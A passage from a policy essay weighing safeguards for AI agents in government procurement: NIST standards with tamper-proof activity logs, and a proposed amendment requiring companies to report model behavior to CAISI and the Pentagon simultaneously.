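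Another approach is to have a civilian body write the standard and the buyer enforce it. A House bill described in Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) would give NIST a year to write standards for AI agents, including tamper-proof logs of what they do. The standards would be voluntary for most organizations, but the bill would push federal contractors to meet them. The Pentagon then couldn't lower the pass mark on day 25, and NIST would gain some of a buyer's leverage over vendors. Of these safeguards, this one protects best against haste, as long as nobody can waive the standard to meet a deadline.

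The most useful change for the agency with the power station would be adding a sentence to the Banks-Gillibrand bill that requires companies to send their reports on model behavior to CAISI and the Pentagon at the same time. The details of a theft or a spy investigation could stay with the Pentagon. CAISI would learn about dangerous behavior within the same seven days, without depending on the Pentagon to pass on bad news about its own supplier.
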